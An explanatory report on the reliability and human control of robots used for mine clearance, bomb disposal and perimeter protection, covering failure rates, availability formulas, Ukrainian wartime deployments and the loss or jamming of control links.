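# Robots in mine clearance, bomb disposal and perimeter protection: reliability and human control

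## The machines, their work and the people near them

Robots for mine clearance, bomb disposal and perimeter protection do work in which an explosion or an armed intruder could kill a person nearby. Bomb squads send small tracked vehicles up to suspicious objects. Demining organisations drive heavy machines over mined fields. Guards at bases, airports and power stations send vehicles along the fence, and a few armies have installed fixed guns on their perimeters that a soldier aims and fires from a control room. The machines look very different, but they all put distance between a person and the hazard, and a person still steers most of them with a joystick and a screen.

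Operating a robot from a distance helps the operator more than anyone else. The technician who recovers a broken robot, the guard who shares a path with a patrol vehicle and the farmer who ploughs a field years after it was cleared all depend on how well the machine worked and what it did when it broke down.

### A package, a field and a fence

Suppose somebody leaves a suitcase in a railway station. Police clear the hall, and a bomb technician drives a robot towards the suitcase from behind cover, watching through its cameras. The robot usually has a jointed arm with a gripper, and often a disrupter, a tool that breaks up an explosive device before it can work as intended. The technician looks at the suitcase from several sides, decides whether to open, move or disrupt it, and uses the robot to carry out that decision.

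The main hazard is blast and fragments from the suitcase. These threaten the technician chiefly when the robot breaks down and the technician has to walk up to the case, and they threaten passers-by if the police set the cordon too close. A shot from the robot's disrupter can also injure anyone in its path, and the robot's arm can crush a hand while the crew is fitting tools to it.

The same sort of robot is now moving into minefields. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches production of Sapper's Assistant first individual robotic demining system* describes a machine small enough to carry on foot. Its chassis can be fitted with an arm, a camera, a water-jet disrupter or a module for hauling away remnants of ammunition. It goes ahead of the sapper (the specialist who finds and removes explosives), who decides from a distance what to do. The developer, Ukraine's Demining Cluster, announced a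 first production run of 100, which does not show how well the robot works.

A flail has a rotating shaft that swings chains with hammers on their ends to beat the ground. A tiller does a similar job with teeth on a drum. The operator drives the machine up and down the field in overlapping lanes while the tool cuts the vegetation, breaks the soil and detonates or smashes mines. Deminers call this ground preparation, because people with detectors or dogs normally come in afterwards. The largest machines weigh about 20 tonnes, according to Ukraine's deputy economy minister Ihor Bezkaravainyi in Radio Svoboda's *174 тисячі квадратних кілометрів небезпеки*, and light ones weigh roughly a tenth of that. The operator therefore has to stay clear of the mine's blast, whatever the tool throws out, and the vehicle itself.

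Operators' distance from the danger varies widely. North of Kyiv, a Reuters reporter watched Oleksandr Liatsevych work from inside a portable steel cage with reinforced windows (The Straits Times, *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines*). He wore virtual reality glasses and used a joystick to guide an excavator that was digging up earth full of unexploded ordnance a few metres from him. The cage protects him at least as much as the distance does. In the woods nearby, Olha Kava, in a vest and visor, was searching for an anti-personnel mine by hand.

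People who use the land later have the least protection. They have no cage or visor and don't know that a machine passed over it. After a Ukrainian serviceman stepped on a mine while collecting firewood, the clearance charity HALO Trust began work in the area that Reuters visited. Russian mines have killed or injured more than 1,700 people in Ukraine since 2022, according to the count accompanying the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Three times Kyiv's area* (2026).

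A patrol robot follows a route along a fence at about walking pace, films what it passes, and alerts a guard when its software detects a person or an open gate. Most patrol robots are unarmed, but they are heavy enough to injure someone in a collision, and their large batteries can burn. The people within reach are guards on foot, maintenance staff, and any passer-by who has wandered in or is lying on the path.

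Armed perimeter protection uses a fixed, remotely operated machine gun on a motorised mount with day and thermal cameras. South Korea's SGR-A1 is the best-known example. The machine itself is the main hazard. Its bullets carry far beyond the fence, so they endanger farmers on the other side and soldiers returning from patrol. An armourer who clears a jam while the mount is powered is also at risk.

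### Who decides what

In remote control, a person directs each movement from a distance, by radio or cable. Liatsevych's excavator and most disposal robots work this way. In supervised autonomy, the machine chooses its own movements or actions while a person watches and can intervene. Patrol robots usually make their rounds this way.

For a single risky action, such as firing or sounding an alarm, designers can also choose between prior authorisation, where the machine may not act until a person approves, and a veto, where it acts unless a person stops it in time. A manufacturer can truthfully call either one human control, and they may produce the same result when the guard is attentive and the radio link works. If the guard is away or the link drops, a machine that needs prior authorisation does nothing, while one subject to a veto goes ahead. A veto's effectiveness therefore depends on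 the time it allows and the attention of the person who holds it.

These arrangements apply to individual functions, so one machine can combine several of them. An armed vehicle on a perimeter road might drive itself along the fence while a guard watches (supervised autonomy). When it detects somebody, it might sound a siren after ten seconds unless the guard cancels (veto). Its gun might move and fire only when a person works the controls (remote control). The question of whether that vehicle is "autonomous" has no single useful answer. Similarly, an operator can steer a flail along every lane while the machine holds its digging depth automatically.

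Sources in this field often label machines loosely. TechRadar's *Ukraine is getting ground robots to carry out one of the riskiest* (2026) calls a six-wheeled vehicle that lays barrier wire both "remotely operated" and "autonomous". It also reports that soldiers of the 16th Separate Support Brigade operate the vehicle from cover, so the vehicle is remotely controlled. LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's list of what goes into a modern demining machine, which includes longer-range remote control, "elements of automation", telemetry and soil sensors. The list does not specify which functions are automated.

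Automation can also happen outside the machine. HALO Trust trains software to find mines and other explosives in drone photographs, with about 70 per cent accuracy so far, according to The Straits Times. That figure does not distinguish missed mines from harmless objects flagged by the software, which are very different mistakes for a deminer.

### Doing the job and doing no harm

Reliability means that a machine does its job, and safety means that it harms nobody. Neither guarantees the other, but they overlap, since a robot that breaks down next to a bomb may force a person to approach it.

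A patrol robot that halts whenever its sensors are in doubt will stop for a plastic bag, rain or its own shadow. It will never run anybody over, but it will also never finish a patrol. After a week the guards will probably switch it off or loosen its settings, and the safety will be lost. A mine-clearing flail that runs all season without a fault would have a very high mean time between failures (MTBF), which is total operating time divided by the number of failures in that time. It would also have high availability, the share of time in which a machine is fit for use. Neither figure includes missed mines. The flail can cover every metre of the field on schedule and still leave a live mine behind because the ground dipped or the mine lay deeper than the hammers reached. The farmer's concern is the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the machine and all follow-up work have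 finished.

Safety also depends on what a machine does after something goes wrong. Engineers use the term "safe state" for the condition a machine should enter after a fault so that it harms nobody. Stopping is good enough for a patrol robot on an empty path, but the same robot creates a new hazard if it stops across a fire exit or on a vehicle track.

Designers have to decide before a fault occurs what the safe state is for each task. A mine-clearing flail must stop turning and its vehicle must stop moving, but the vehicle may then be standing in uncleared ground, and somebody has to get it out. A disposal robot holding a suspected bomb is a harder case, because if a fault cuts power to the arm and the gripper opens, the robot drops the bomb. Its safe state is more likely to be a locked arm that keeps its hold and a disrupter that cannot fire. A gun must not fire or move its barrel, though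 it may still be loaded when the armourer arrives.

### When something causes the failure

Some failures come from inside the machine, such as a burst hose, a corroded connector or software that hangs. A provoked failure is one caused by deliberate interference or by the hazard the machine was sent to deal with. Examples include a person jamming a patrol robot's radio link and a mine wrecking a flail's chains.

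A breakdown and damage from an attack can look identical from the control position, because in both cases the machine stops responding. They need different remedies, since better maintenance prevents burst hoses but does little against an attacker. Nor can a buyer use a mean time between failures (MTBF) measured on a quiet test ground to predict how long the machine will last under fire.

In Ukraine, demining machines and their crews come under physical attack. RBC-Ukraine's *Европейские производители машин для разминирования наращивают поставки в Украину* reports that a Russian Lancet attack drone damaged a DOK-ING MV-10, a large Croatian demining machine, which Ukrainian and Croatian specialists rebuilt in autumn 2025. In TSN's *"Полювання" на саперів та 174 тисячі км мінних полів*, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, accuses Russia of attacking deminers on purpose and names two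 men who died in June 2026 while clearing land in the Kherson region. An operator who stands well back from a flail is well protected from the mine under it, but much less so from a drone whose pilot is looking for the operator.

Nobody outside the armies can say how many robots fail this way. Ukraine claims to have hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone (Vivdych, 2026), but the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the whole period since 2022 stood at 3,213 on 23 November. The figure for one year should not exceed the total for the whole period, but perhaps one count includes every hit and the other only destroyed machines. Both figures are claims by a party to the war.

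### Ukraine in 2026

The largest published figures for the use of these machines are for Ukraine, though the most quoted one is easily misread. The country's armed forces completed 31,398 ground-robot missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry figures reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The monthly figures in LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026) total 171,253 missions over ten months.

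Very little of that is demining. The robots mostly carry ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back, because small attack drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. The exact share is unclear because there is no published number of demining missions. *112,000 missions since start of year* (2026), an earlier report carried by Censor.NET, presents all the missions up to early September as logistics and evacuation. LB.ua puts "most" of October's missions in those categories, and the Kyiv Independent lists demining among several uses but gives no separate figure.

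The series also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because it leaves out failed missions. According to the Kyiv Independent, the military's Delta software logs each successful mission, and the unit earns points that it can spend on equipment. Units therefore have a good reason to log every mission that qualifies.

The only evidence on combat demining is what the units themselves claim. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says that robots already remove about 60 per cent of the anti-personnel mines in its area. It also says that 30 kilometres of routes have been cleared around Shandryholove, in the Donetsk region, with no casualties among the sappers, and that on one very difficult section robots finished in two nights what two companies of sappers would have needed a week to do. These claims come from another Censor.NET report, *3rd Army Corps was first in world to use remote-controlled demining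 vehicles*, which includes no independent check of them. The 60 per cent figure needs particular care because calculating it requires knowing how many mines the area holds. Clearing a route for an assault is a different job from making a field fit to plough. The corps also uses ground robots to lay mines, covering up to 200 metres of terrain per crew per day.

Humanitarian demining, which returns land to civilians, has its own fleet, counted separately. The defence ministry counted 316 demining machines in June 2026, according to LB.ua, most of them foreign makes such as GCS, DOK-ING and Bozena. In a Radio Svoboda article, Bezkaravainyi also describes an "ultralight" class, in effect a cheap ground robot with demining tools attached. He says that it is already in mass use and that nothing like it existed before. He gives no clearance results for it, and according to the article's introduction,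 sappers still do the most dangerous work by hand.

Demining covers large areas, and machines account for only part of them. The State Special Transport Service, a branch of the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, claims to have "surveyed and cleared" over 230,000 hectares (2,300 square kilometres) and neutralised more than 260,000 explosive items since it took up humanitarian demining. That is little more than one item per hectare, and the area includes survey as well as clearance, by all methods. Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, told a conference in Brussels in November that the country had returned 5,000 square kilometres to use in 2026, of which 200 were cleared of mines, TSN reports. On those figures, about 96 per cent of the returned land came back without clearance. Operators cleared 691 hectares in October under the state-funded programme for farmland, according to the economy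 ministry's *Підсумки гуманітарного розмінування за жовтень*.

In *Автопарк, що не працює* ("A fleet that does not work"), the same ministry counts 324 demining machines on the books of state services and of international and commercial operators. Only 131 of them, or 40 per cent, work in the fields. This is not quite an availability figure, because a machine in perfect order can stand idle for lack of a contract or a trained crew, but repair is clearly part of the problem. Ukraine's State Emergency Service has about 100 demining machines, and its deputy head, Roman Prymush, said in Brussels that they need a whole system of support. The EU is giving the service money for repairs so that its machines do not stand idle, TSN reports. The manufacturer GCS opened a service centre in Kyiv in 2025 and sent its mechanics to the fields more than a hundred times that year, according to RBC-Ukraine.

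## How often field robots break down

Idle machines and repair visits show that breakdowns matter in demining, but a buyer cannot work out from them how often a machine will fail per hour of work. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, cites manufacturers who claim a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 40,000 to 100,000 hours for industrial robots. The best-known figures for field robots are about twenty years old and range from 6 to 20 hours. Sales claims are weaker evidence than counts of real failures, but exaggeration alone can hardly explain a gap of more than a thousandfold. A disposal robot has to cope with rain, rubble and a draining battery, and its operator sees only what its cameras show, whereas a factory arm repeats one movement on a clean, level floor with mains power.

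### Three formulas

If ten robots run for 12 hours each and fail 15 times between them, their MTBF (operating time over failures) is 120/15, or 8 hours. That figure leaves out how long each repair takes, which is where availability comes in:

A = MTBF / (MTBF + mean downtime)

Downtime runs from the failure until the machine is fit for use again, so it includes the wait for a spare part. A robot with a mean time between failures of 8 hours and a mean downtime of 2 hours has an availability of 80 per cent.

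Availability is easy to miscalculate because the time between failures and the repair time must be measured on the same basis. A police robot that works one hour a day and has an MTBF of 8 operating hours breaks down about once every eight working days. If each repair takes a day, the robot is available roughly eight days out of nine, or 89 per cent of the time. Combining 8 operating hours with 24 hours of repair would wrongly give 25 per cent.

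For a bomb technician, the useful number is mission reliability, the probability that the robot gets through a task of length t without failing. If the failure rate is constant, it is:

R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

A constant failure rate means that the robot is as likely to fail in the next minute as in any other, however long it has already run. The chance of surviving an hour is the chance of surviving one minute raised to the sixtieth power, and as the steps get shorter this calculation becomes an exponential. For a two-hour task, an MTBF of 6 hours gives a survival chance of exp(−2/6), or 72 per cent, and an MTBF of 20 hours gives exp(−2/20), or 90 per cent. The robot with the 6-hour MTBF fails in more than one task in four, and after each failure a technician may have to decide whether to approach the bomb.

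The formula also shows why an MTBF is a poor guide to lifespan. Since exp(−1) is 0.37, only 37 per cent of machines reach their MTBF without a failure. Sickler rightly mocks the claim that a new robot will run for up to 43 years before it fails. The figure seems to come from spreading 100,000 hours over working weeks of about 45 hours, which treats an average failure rate as a guarantee for a single machine.

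### When the failure rate changes

The constant rate is a convenient assumption, and in this work it fails in at least three ways.

A flail's chains, hammers and bearings wear out, so they are more likely to break in their last week than in their first. The formula therefore overestimates the risk of breakdown for a new machine and underestimates it for an old one.

Blast damage also accumulates, but with each mine detonated rather than each hour of use. According to Ukrinform's *How "Zmiy" robot clears most challenging areas on frontline*, the Ukrainian Zmiy flail can withstand the detonation of two anti-tank mines. In TASS's *Russia's Belogor heavy-duty robot deployed for mine clearing in Donbass*, the head of a Russian demining company claims that the working unit of its Belogor machine can withstand six. Neither claim comes with test results. If the claims are roughly right, the number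 of mines a machine has set off is a better guide to whether it will break down than its operating hours. Some specifications for mine-clearing equipment exclude blast failures from the MTBF, so a buyer needs to ask which failures the figure includes.

Repairs can also leave faults behind. A mechanic may seat a connector badly or replace the wrong part, and the machine soon fails again. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) offers weak evidence of this from a fleet of 96 research robots, none of them built for explosives or patrols. The fleet's nine hardware faults affected only six robots, while faults occurring at random would be expected to affect eight or nine. The 19 computing and network faults, by contrast, affected 18 robots, about as many as chance would produce. Nine faults are too few to prove much, and a robot can also have repeated faults because it was badly made. Either way,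 a robot that has just had a hardware fault deserves less trust than the average robot in the fleet.

Conditions change within a single task as well. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), the researchers timed how long their robots walked before the safety operator had to step in. They describe the intervals as following a Poisson distribution, the pattern that goes with a constant rate, yet they also report that the operator intervened often in some parts of a mission and hardly at all in others. The second observation sits badly with a constant rate. (They counted interventions, which are much more frequent than breakdowns.)

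*Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) proposed letting the failure rate depend on operating conditions. As an invented example, suppose a robot has a mean time between failures of 40 hours on tarmac and 5 hours in mud. Its chance of completing one hour on each without a failure is exp(−(1/40 + 1/5)), or 80 per cent. The hour in mud accounts for nearly all the risk, so a planner may look for a drier route. The separate rates are hard to get because hardly anybody has published even one.

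### The early counts

People still quote the figures from *Reliability analysis of mobile robots* (2003), in which Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy of the University of South Florida logged the failures of 13 robots over two years. The robots included seven models from three manufacturers. Their mean time between failures (MTBF) averaged 8 hours, and they were available less than half the time.

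A year later the group had 15 robots and three years of records. *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures* (Carlson, Murphy and Nelson, 2004) reports a mean time between failures of 24 hours and an availability of 54 per cent. Others who repeat these averages often omit the paper's warning that the time between failures and the time to repair varied too widely for the means to predict future failures reliably.

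The range of 6 to 20 hours comes from *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005), which drew on ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV). One study covered the short, harsh deployment of robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center. Another was the two-year record of 13 robots. The other eight were field tests by an army test office at Fort Leonard Wood in Missouri, including a 1997 test called PANTHER with 35 failures in 32 days.

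The studies disagree about which part fails most often. Effectors, the parts with which a robot moves itself or acts on things, caused 50 per cent of failures in one study, while the control system caused 54 per cent in another. In the 2003 paper, the platform itself was the most common source of failure among field robots, at 42 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the control system. In the follow-up, which covered all types of robot, the control system was the most common source, at 32 per cent.

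These differences probably arise because the studies cover different machines doing different jobs. Rubble can damage tracks and arms, and a vehicle with a newly fitted remote-control kit is likely to have trouble with the kit. Carlson and Murphy list unstable control systems, platforms built for a narrow range of conditions, and limited radio range and bandwidth among the common causes of failure. The categories also contribute to the differences, because "platform" and "effector" do not cover quite the same parts. A buyer who reads one of these studies and spends the whole budget on better electronics could easily be addressing a problem that their own robots don't have.

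### Physical and human failures

Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, classified 44 examples of failure from 13 studies, first by cause. Physical failures arise within the robotic system, for instance in an effector, a sensor, the power supply, the control system or the communications. Human failures arise from what a person did, and Carlson divides them into slips and mistakes. Pushing the wrong lever when trying to raise the arm is a slip, while driving the robot into a gap in the wrong belief that it will fit is a mistake. Slips were more common than mistakes in her examples.

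Clearer labels and better-spaced controls reduce slips, whereas mistakes call for training or a better view of the robot's surroundings. If every stuck remotely controlled robot is logged as a robot failure, the records will show neither kind of human error.

Carlson also classified failures by their impact and by whether a crew could repair them in the field. In one group of studies, two-thirds of the failures could be repaired there. In another source, 94 per cent of failures halted the task until the robot was repaired. These failures are a bigger problem for bomb squads than for most users, because a mechanic has to reach the robot to repair it in the field, and the robot may be next to a suspected bomb.

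The classification also explains some of the spread in the results. Carlson notes that the range of 6 to 20 hours depends on how failure is defined. For example, logs may differ on whether a camera that flickers for a minute has failed or is only a nuisance.

### Later test results

The best public record of a military robot improving, though it is getting old, is that of iRobot's Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle (SUGV). The robot weighed about 15 kilograms, and US infantry intended to send it into buildings and tunnels and up to suspected improvised bombs. *Early Infantry Brigade Combat Team (E-IBCT)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), found that it fell well short of its reliability requirement in 2009. The U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) puts that year's result at 9.7 hours between system aborts, which are failures that make the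 robot unusable.

iRobot then changed the design. The Army lists better seals on the drive motors, changes to the motors themselves and less electromagnetic interference. DOT&E's *E-IBCT SUGV* adds new software, stiffer flippers and improved circuit boards. In a user test in September 2010, with two infantry companies working through three 96-hour scenarios, the robot reached 178 hours between system aborts against a requirement of 42. A developmental test two months earlier had given 339 hours. DOT&E remarks that developmental tests tend to produce better results than operational ones, because soldiers in the field work in a more complex and demanding environment. Here the first figure was nearly twice the second.

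An eighteenfold improvement in a year is impressive but uncertain. DOT&E also counted lesser failures, which degrade the robot without disabling it, and the user test gave the same figure of 178 hours for those, which suggests that very few failures occurred. If there was just one in 178 hours of running, a standard calculation would support 90 per cent confidence only that the true average time between failures was above about 46 hours. That would still meet the requirement, but by a thin margin.

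The table applies the constant-rate formula to these results. Its last two rows count only system aborts, so they look better than they should compared with the other rows.

| Robots and period | Mean time between failures | Chance of completing a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Ten field studies, lowest figure | 6 hours | 72% |
| Ten field studies, highest figure | 20 hours | 90% |
| 13 robots over two years | 8 hours | 78% |
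| 15 robots over three years | 24 hours | 92% |
| SUGV, 2009 user test | 9.7 hours | 81% |
| SUGV, 2010 user test | 178 hours | 99% |

Less public evidence on breakdowns is available after 2010. Mobility Engineering's *Fort Hood Soldiers Put Army's Latest Robot to the Test* describes a four-day trial of the MTRS II, a newer US Army disposal robot, in which soldiers dealt with simulated bombs and mines and gave their opinions. A four-day trial can reveal an awkward controller, but it is too short to measure a high MTBF. DOK-ING, the Croatian manufacturer, says it upgraded the mechanics, electronics and software of its M160 remote flail under US military standards. This describes the engineering process but does not establish how often the flail breaks down.

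There seems to be no published failure rate for disposal robots or flails, and manufacturers do not appear to publish the mean time between failures for their current models. Armies and manufacturers must hold such records, since they could not order spare parts sensibly without them.

### What other robots show in 2025 and 2026

Recent field data is mixed and comes mostly from research robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* records 30 fault incidents on 22 of its 96 robots during one run. Nineteen began with computing or the network, nine with hardware, and two with a robot that was not ready, for example because it was switched off. The computing and network faults lasted a median of 15 minutes, which is tolerable in a laboratory but a long time for a disposal robot to be stopped beside a bomb.

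*MOSAIC* (2026) describes a team of robots rehearsing lunar missions outdoors. Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, was inactive for 31.8 per cent of the mission time because of technical problems at the start. Troubleshooting took up about a fifth of the operators' workload. Spot's availability was therefore at most 68 per cent, which is comparable to the figures in Carlson and Murphy's logs, although it reflects trouble in a single deployment.

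*ALFRED* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A wheeled robot with an arm, built from commercially available parts, surveyed a forest every month for a year. It made 528 traversals and never missed a scheduled one, although its batteries were deteriorating. But with a monthly schedule, the team could have spent three weeks repairing the robot without missing a survey, whereas a robot that patrols a fence every night can be out of service for only a few hours.

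Ukrainian units have far more experience of hard use, but they describe it in anecdotes. 24 Канал's *Болото, оптоволокно та ще 70 тисяч на доробки* reports on a workshop where the Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion, repair dozens of ground robots used to carry supplies. Mud is one of the main problems. Both wheeled and tracked robots get stuck in it, and some then burn out their motors. Flying drones leave behind kilometres of optical fibre, which winds round the robots' wheels and tracks. One repairer estimates that frost can cut the range by about 30 per cent. Some robots are lost within ten minutes, while others work for months.

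An average over those robots would describe hardly any of them, and it would mix breakdowns with damage from enemy fire. A new robot rarely goes straight to work. The workshop's repairers first test it, find its weak points and add equipment worth 60,000 to 70,000 hryvnias. One manufacturer brought them a new battery that lasted 11 kilometres in a trial, but an average mission for the unit can be 20 kilometres.

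### Making breakdowns rarer and repairs shorter

The Ukrainian company Rovertech has redesigned the Zmiy ("serpent"), its remotely controlled mine-clearing flail, to run longer between servicing stops. Co-founder Borys Drozhak says in LB.ua's *Українська Rovertech представила оновлений НРК для розмінування Змій* (2026) that crews had to stop the previous version every 50 minutes. The company expects the new one to run for up to three hours. Rovertech replaced the petrol engine with an electric drive, sealed the machine against dust and made it simpler to service. It also raised the working speed from 1–1.5 to 2 kilometres an hour. By these figures, the old machine cleared about a kilometre between stops, and the new one should clear up to six.

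24 Канал reports that the battery lasts nearly three hours when the hammers dig 18 centimetres into the ground. UA.NEWS's *The Ukrainian "Zmiy" demining robot has been upgraded and put into production* treats both numbers as running time and does not mention servicing. The new machine may need no servicing for three hours, or it may have to stop then because the battery is flat. Either way, the interval between planned stops is not an MTBF, which measures the time between unplanned stops. Rovertech had built only about ten of the machines when 24 Канал reported on them, probably too few to establish a trustworthy failure rate.

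Longer intervals between service stops are still useful. If a stop takes ten minutes (an assumed figure), the old Zmiy would spend 17 per cent of its working day standing still and the new one 5 per cent. Someone also has to go to the machine at each stop, and it may be in or near a minefield.

Sealing is the simplest of the measures. A working flail constantly throws up dust, which gets into bearings, filters and connectors. The SUGV's engineers put better seals on its motors for much the same reason. But a sealed housing also traps heat, so the designer has to find another way to cool the parts inside. Seals also don't stop optical fibre from winding round an axle.

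Modular parts shorten repairs but do not make failures less likely. Rovertech builds the Zmiy's electronics and chassis in modules and supplies kits of spares, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Inside a plant making Zmii ground drones* (2026). The Belogor's operator claims that a crew can change its working unit in the field within 30 minutes. For a robot with an MTBF of 8 hours, cutting the mean downtime from 8 hours to half an hour raises availability from 50 to 94 per cent.

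Replacing a damaged module only works if a spare is in stock. The Da Vinci Wolves sometimes strip two or three damaged robots to get one working, because spare parts take too long to arrive. One model needed nearly every size of spanner to take apart. *ALFRED*'s builders had to make the software's description of the robot match the new layout after they rearranged the hardware. Otherwise, an arm could be ten centimetres from where the software places it and might hit something.

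Redundancy means carrying a second part that can take over from the first. If one pump has a 90 per cent chance of lasting through a task, two independent pumps, either of which is enough, have a 99 per cent chance. Pumps on a flail are seldom fully independent, though, because the same mine or dust can disable both. Adding parts that must all work lowers reliability. Ten such parts, each 99 per cent reliable, have only about a 90 per cent chance of all working.

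Wheels give a robot a simple form of redundancy. Drozhak told Ukrainska Pravda that a broken track more or less finishes a robot, while a wheeled one can get home on two flat tyres, and that one supply robot returned on a single intact wheel. He sells wheeled robots, but the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) also rated wheels as more reliable and tracks as more prone to breakage, though it said tracks grip better in mud and snow. The choice therefore depends on whether a crew expects broken running gear or robots getting stuck, and crews in Ukraine can expect both.

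Self-tests are the most automated measure against breakdowns. The computer checks voltages, motors, sensors and the radio link, then reports any fault, and a person decides whether to send the robot out. *CostNav* (2025) reproduces a delivery-robot company's account of its morning routine, in which staff clean the robots, do regular maintenance and make sure that each one passes its daily diagnostic tests. Daily tests would be even more useful for a bomb disposal robot, which may sit in a van for weeks and then have to work at once. However, a start-up test will miss faults that take time to develop. *One year in a forest* (2026) lists memory leaks among the causes of software failure on its robot. A leak gradually fills the computer's memory, so a robot can pass its test in the morning and hang in the afternoon. Restarting the robot before an important task is a crude but effective remedy.

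Planned maintenance replaces parts before they break. It helps with parts that wear out, such as chains, hammers and batteries. If a part has a constant failure rate, replacing it early has no benefit, because a used one is no more likely to fail than a new one, and the mechanic may introduce a fault while changing it. A workshop therefore needs dated failure records for each part to draw up a service schedule, and a single MTBF for the whole machine is little help.

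People still do most of this work. A Ukrainian soldier told LB.ua (2025) that his unit's demining robot sometimes jams and needs someone to control it and change its battery. Engineers maintain the equipment, and he said his unit needs more people even though robots have taken over many tasks.

Some robots will fail at a critical moment however well they are designed, so the crew also needs a way to get them back: a winch, a tow line attached beforehand, or a second robot strong enough to drag the first. After the 2010 test, DOT&E recommended a tether for the SUGV, both to extend its range and to pull it out of confined spaces. Recovery equipment shortens downtime and may save a technician from walking up to a bomb to fetch a robot, but it doesn't improve the MTBF.

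## Loss, jamming and takeover of the control signal

A disposal robot with working motors and a full battery can still stop beside a bomb because a wall blocks its radio signal or someone is jamming it. Better seals and quicker repairs don't restore contact with the operator. Someone else can also take over the control signal and drive the robot.

### From the joystick to the motor and back

When an operator pushes a joystick, the control unit measures the stick's position many times a second and sends each reading to the robot by radio as a short digital message. The robot's computer checks that the message has arrived intact, works out a speed for each track or wheel, and passes it to the controllers that feed current to the motors. A processor on the robot compresses the camera's pictures and the radio sends them back to the operator, who watches the result on a screen and adjusts the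 stick.

Each step of remote control takes time, and video usually takes longest because a picture contains far more data than a joystick position. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Makers of ground robots ask for better sensors and communication links* (2004), Arnis Mangolds of Foster-Miller, which made the Talon disposal robot, said the delay could be 0.1 seconds but was more commonly two to three seconds. At 8 kilometres an hour, a robot covers 22 centimetres in 0.1 seconds and 4.4 to 6.7 metres in two to three seconds. An operator who sees a tripwire four metres ahead on the screen may already have driven the robot through it. The operator's reaction time and the time the command takes to reach the robot add to the delay.

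Mangolds added that delayed video could make it nearly impossible to nudge an object half an inch with the arm. His figures are over twenty years old and newer video links are generally faster, but operators still cope with delay in the same way, by moving a little, waiting for the picture to catch up, and moving again. Remote control can be slow for other reasons too. Some safety rules require remotely controlled vehicles, which operators in Ukraine say can be slower than machines with a driver on board, according to Adevărul's *Cum folosește Ucraina inteligența artificială pentru a curăța terenurile minate*, which relays reporting by The Guardian.

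In open space, doubling the distance from the transmitter cuts the received power of the control signal to a quarter. Near the ground, where reflections partly cancel the direct signal, the power can fall to about a sixteenth. This affects small robots because their antennas are usually close to the ground. Walls, hills and wet trees absorb or block much of the remaining signal.

Reception depends on how strong the wanted signal is compared with everything else on the same frequency, including accidental interference from other radios and deliberate jamming. As a robot drives away from its operator and towards a jammer, the operator's signal weakens and the jamming gets stronger. Commands and video can also fail separately. Jamming near the robot can block the commands, leaving the operator watching a robot that no longer responds, while jamming near the operator can block the video, leaving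 the operator to steer blind.

Digital video gives little warning that a robot is nearing the limit of its range, because the picture stays sharp until it suddenly cuts out. An analogue picture gets gradually worse, so the Talon carried both kinds of camera.

### Radio, cable, fibre and satellite

Radio leaves the robot free to turn and reverse, but the signal's range is often shorter than the distance the robot can travel on its battery. Mangolds said the Talon's battery could take it 20 or 30 miles, while its radio reached only 800 metres. A better antenna or a relay on an aircraft might have extended the radio's range to almost a mile. Bomb disposal rarely needed more, since a typical trip was 600 to 800 metres in plain view.

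A cable is much harder to jam than a radio link and can carry sharper pictures. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that iRobot's designers replaced the radio on their PackBot with a cable for bomb disposal because radio transmissions can set off sensitive explosives. But the robot has to drag the cable, which catches on door frames and rubble.

Optical fibre is lighter and reaches much further, and radio jamming does not affect it. Foster-Miller's engineers drove a Talon about four miles on a fibre. When the spool was empty, the robot could drop it and go another 500 yards by radio, using a receiver inside the spool. Fibre breaks easily, though, and a robot that turns back may drive over its own line.

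A satellite link works behind hills that block ordinary radio. In TASS's *Ground-based robotic systems immune to EW when controlled via satellite*, a Russian robot operator claims that electronic warfare (EW), which includes jamming, doesn't stop the link as long as the sky is clear and it isn't raining. This is one soldier's account, given to a state news agency. The link's delay depends on the satellite's orbit. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, but only a few thousandths of a second via a satellite in low orbit. Processing adds to both delays.

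A satellite operator can also cut the control link. In February 2026 SpaceX disconnected the Russian army's unauthorised Starlink terminals at Ukraine's request. Russian supply robots had carried such terminals, and without a connection they stopped and soldiers made the supply runs instead, according to WSFL's *Elon Musk flipped a switch*.

In October, Ukrainian terminals on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began to lose their signal whenever they moved faster than 160 kilometres an hour, according to *Starlink* (2026) from the Greek outlet Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Nobody had warned the units, and one drone crew first blamed the weather. Other units lost aircraft worth millions of dollars before the limit was lifted a week later. A different limit could also stop supply robots, although none drives fast enough to have been affected by this one.

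Crews using satellite links still need backup radios and airborne relays, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. A backup helps most if it fails for different reasons from the main link. A single jammer may block two radios on neighbouring frequencies, but it will not block a fibre-optic cable.

### The watchdog

If a robot kept following its last command after losing its link, it would drive forward until it hit something. An emergency stop on the control unit would not help, because its signal uses the same link. Engineers therefore fit the robot with a watchdog, a timer that each valid message resets. The control unit keeps sending messages even when the operator is not touching the stick. If the messages stop and the timer runs out, the robot automatically enters a safe state. People choose the time limit and the safe state in advance.

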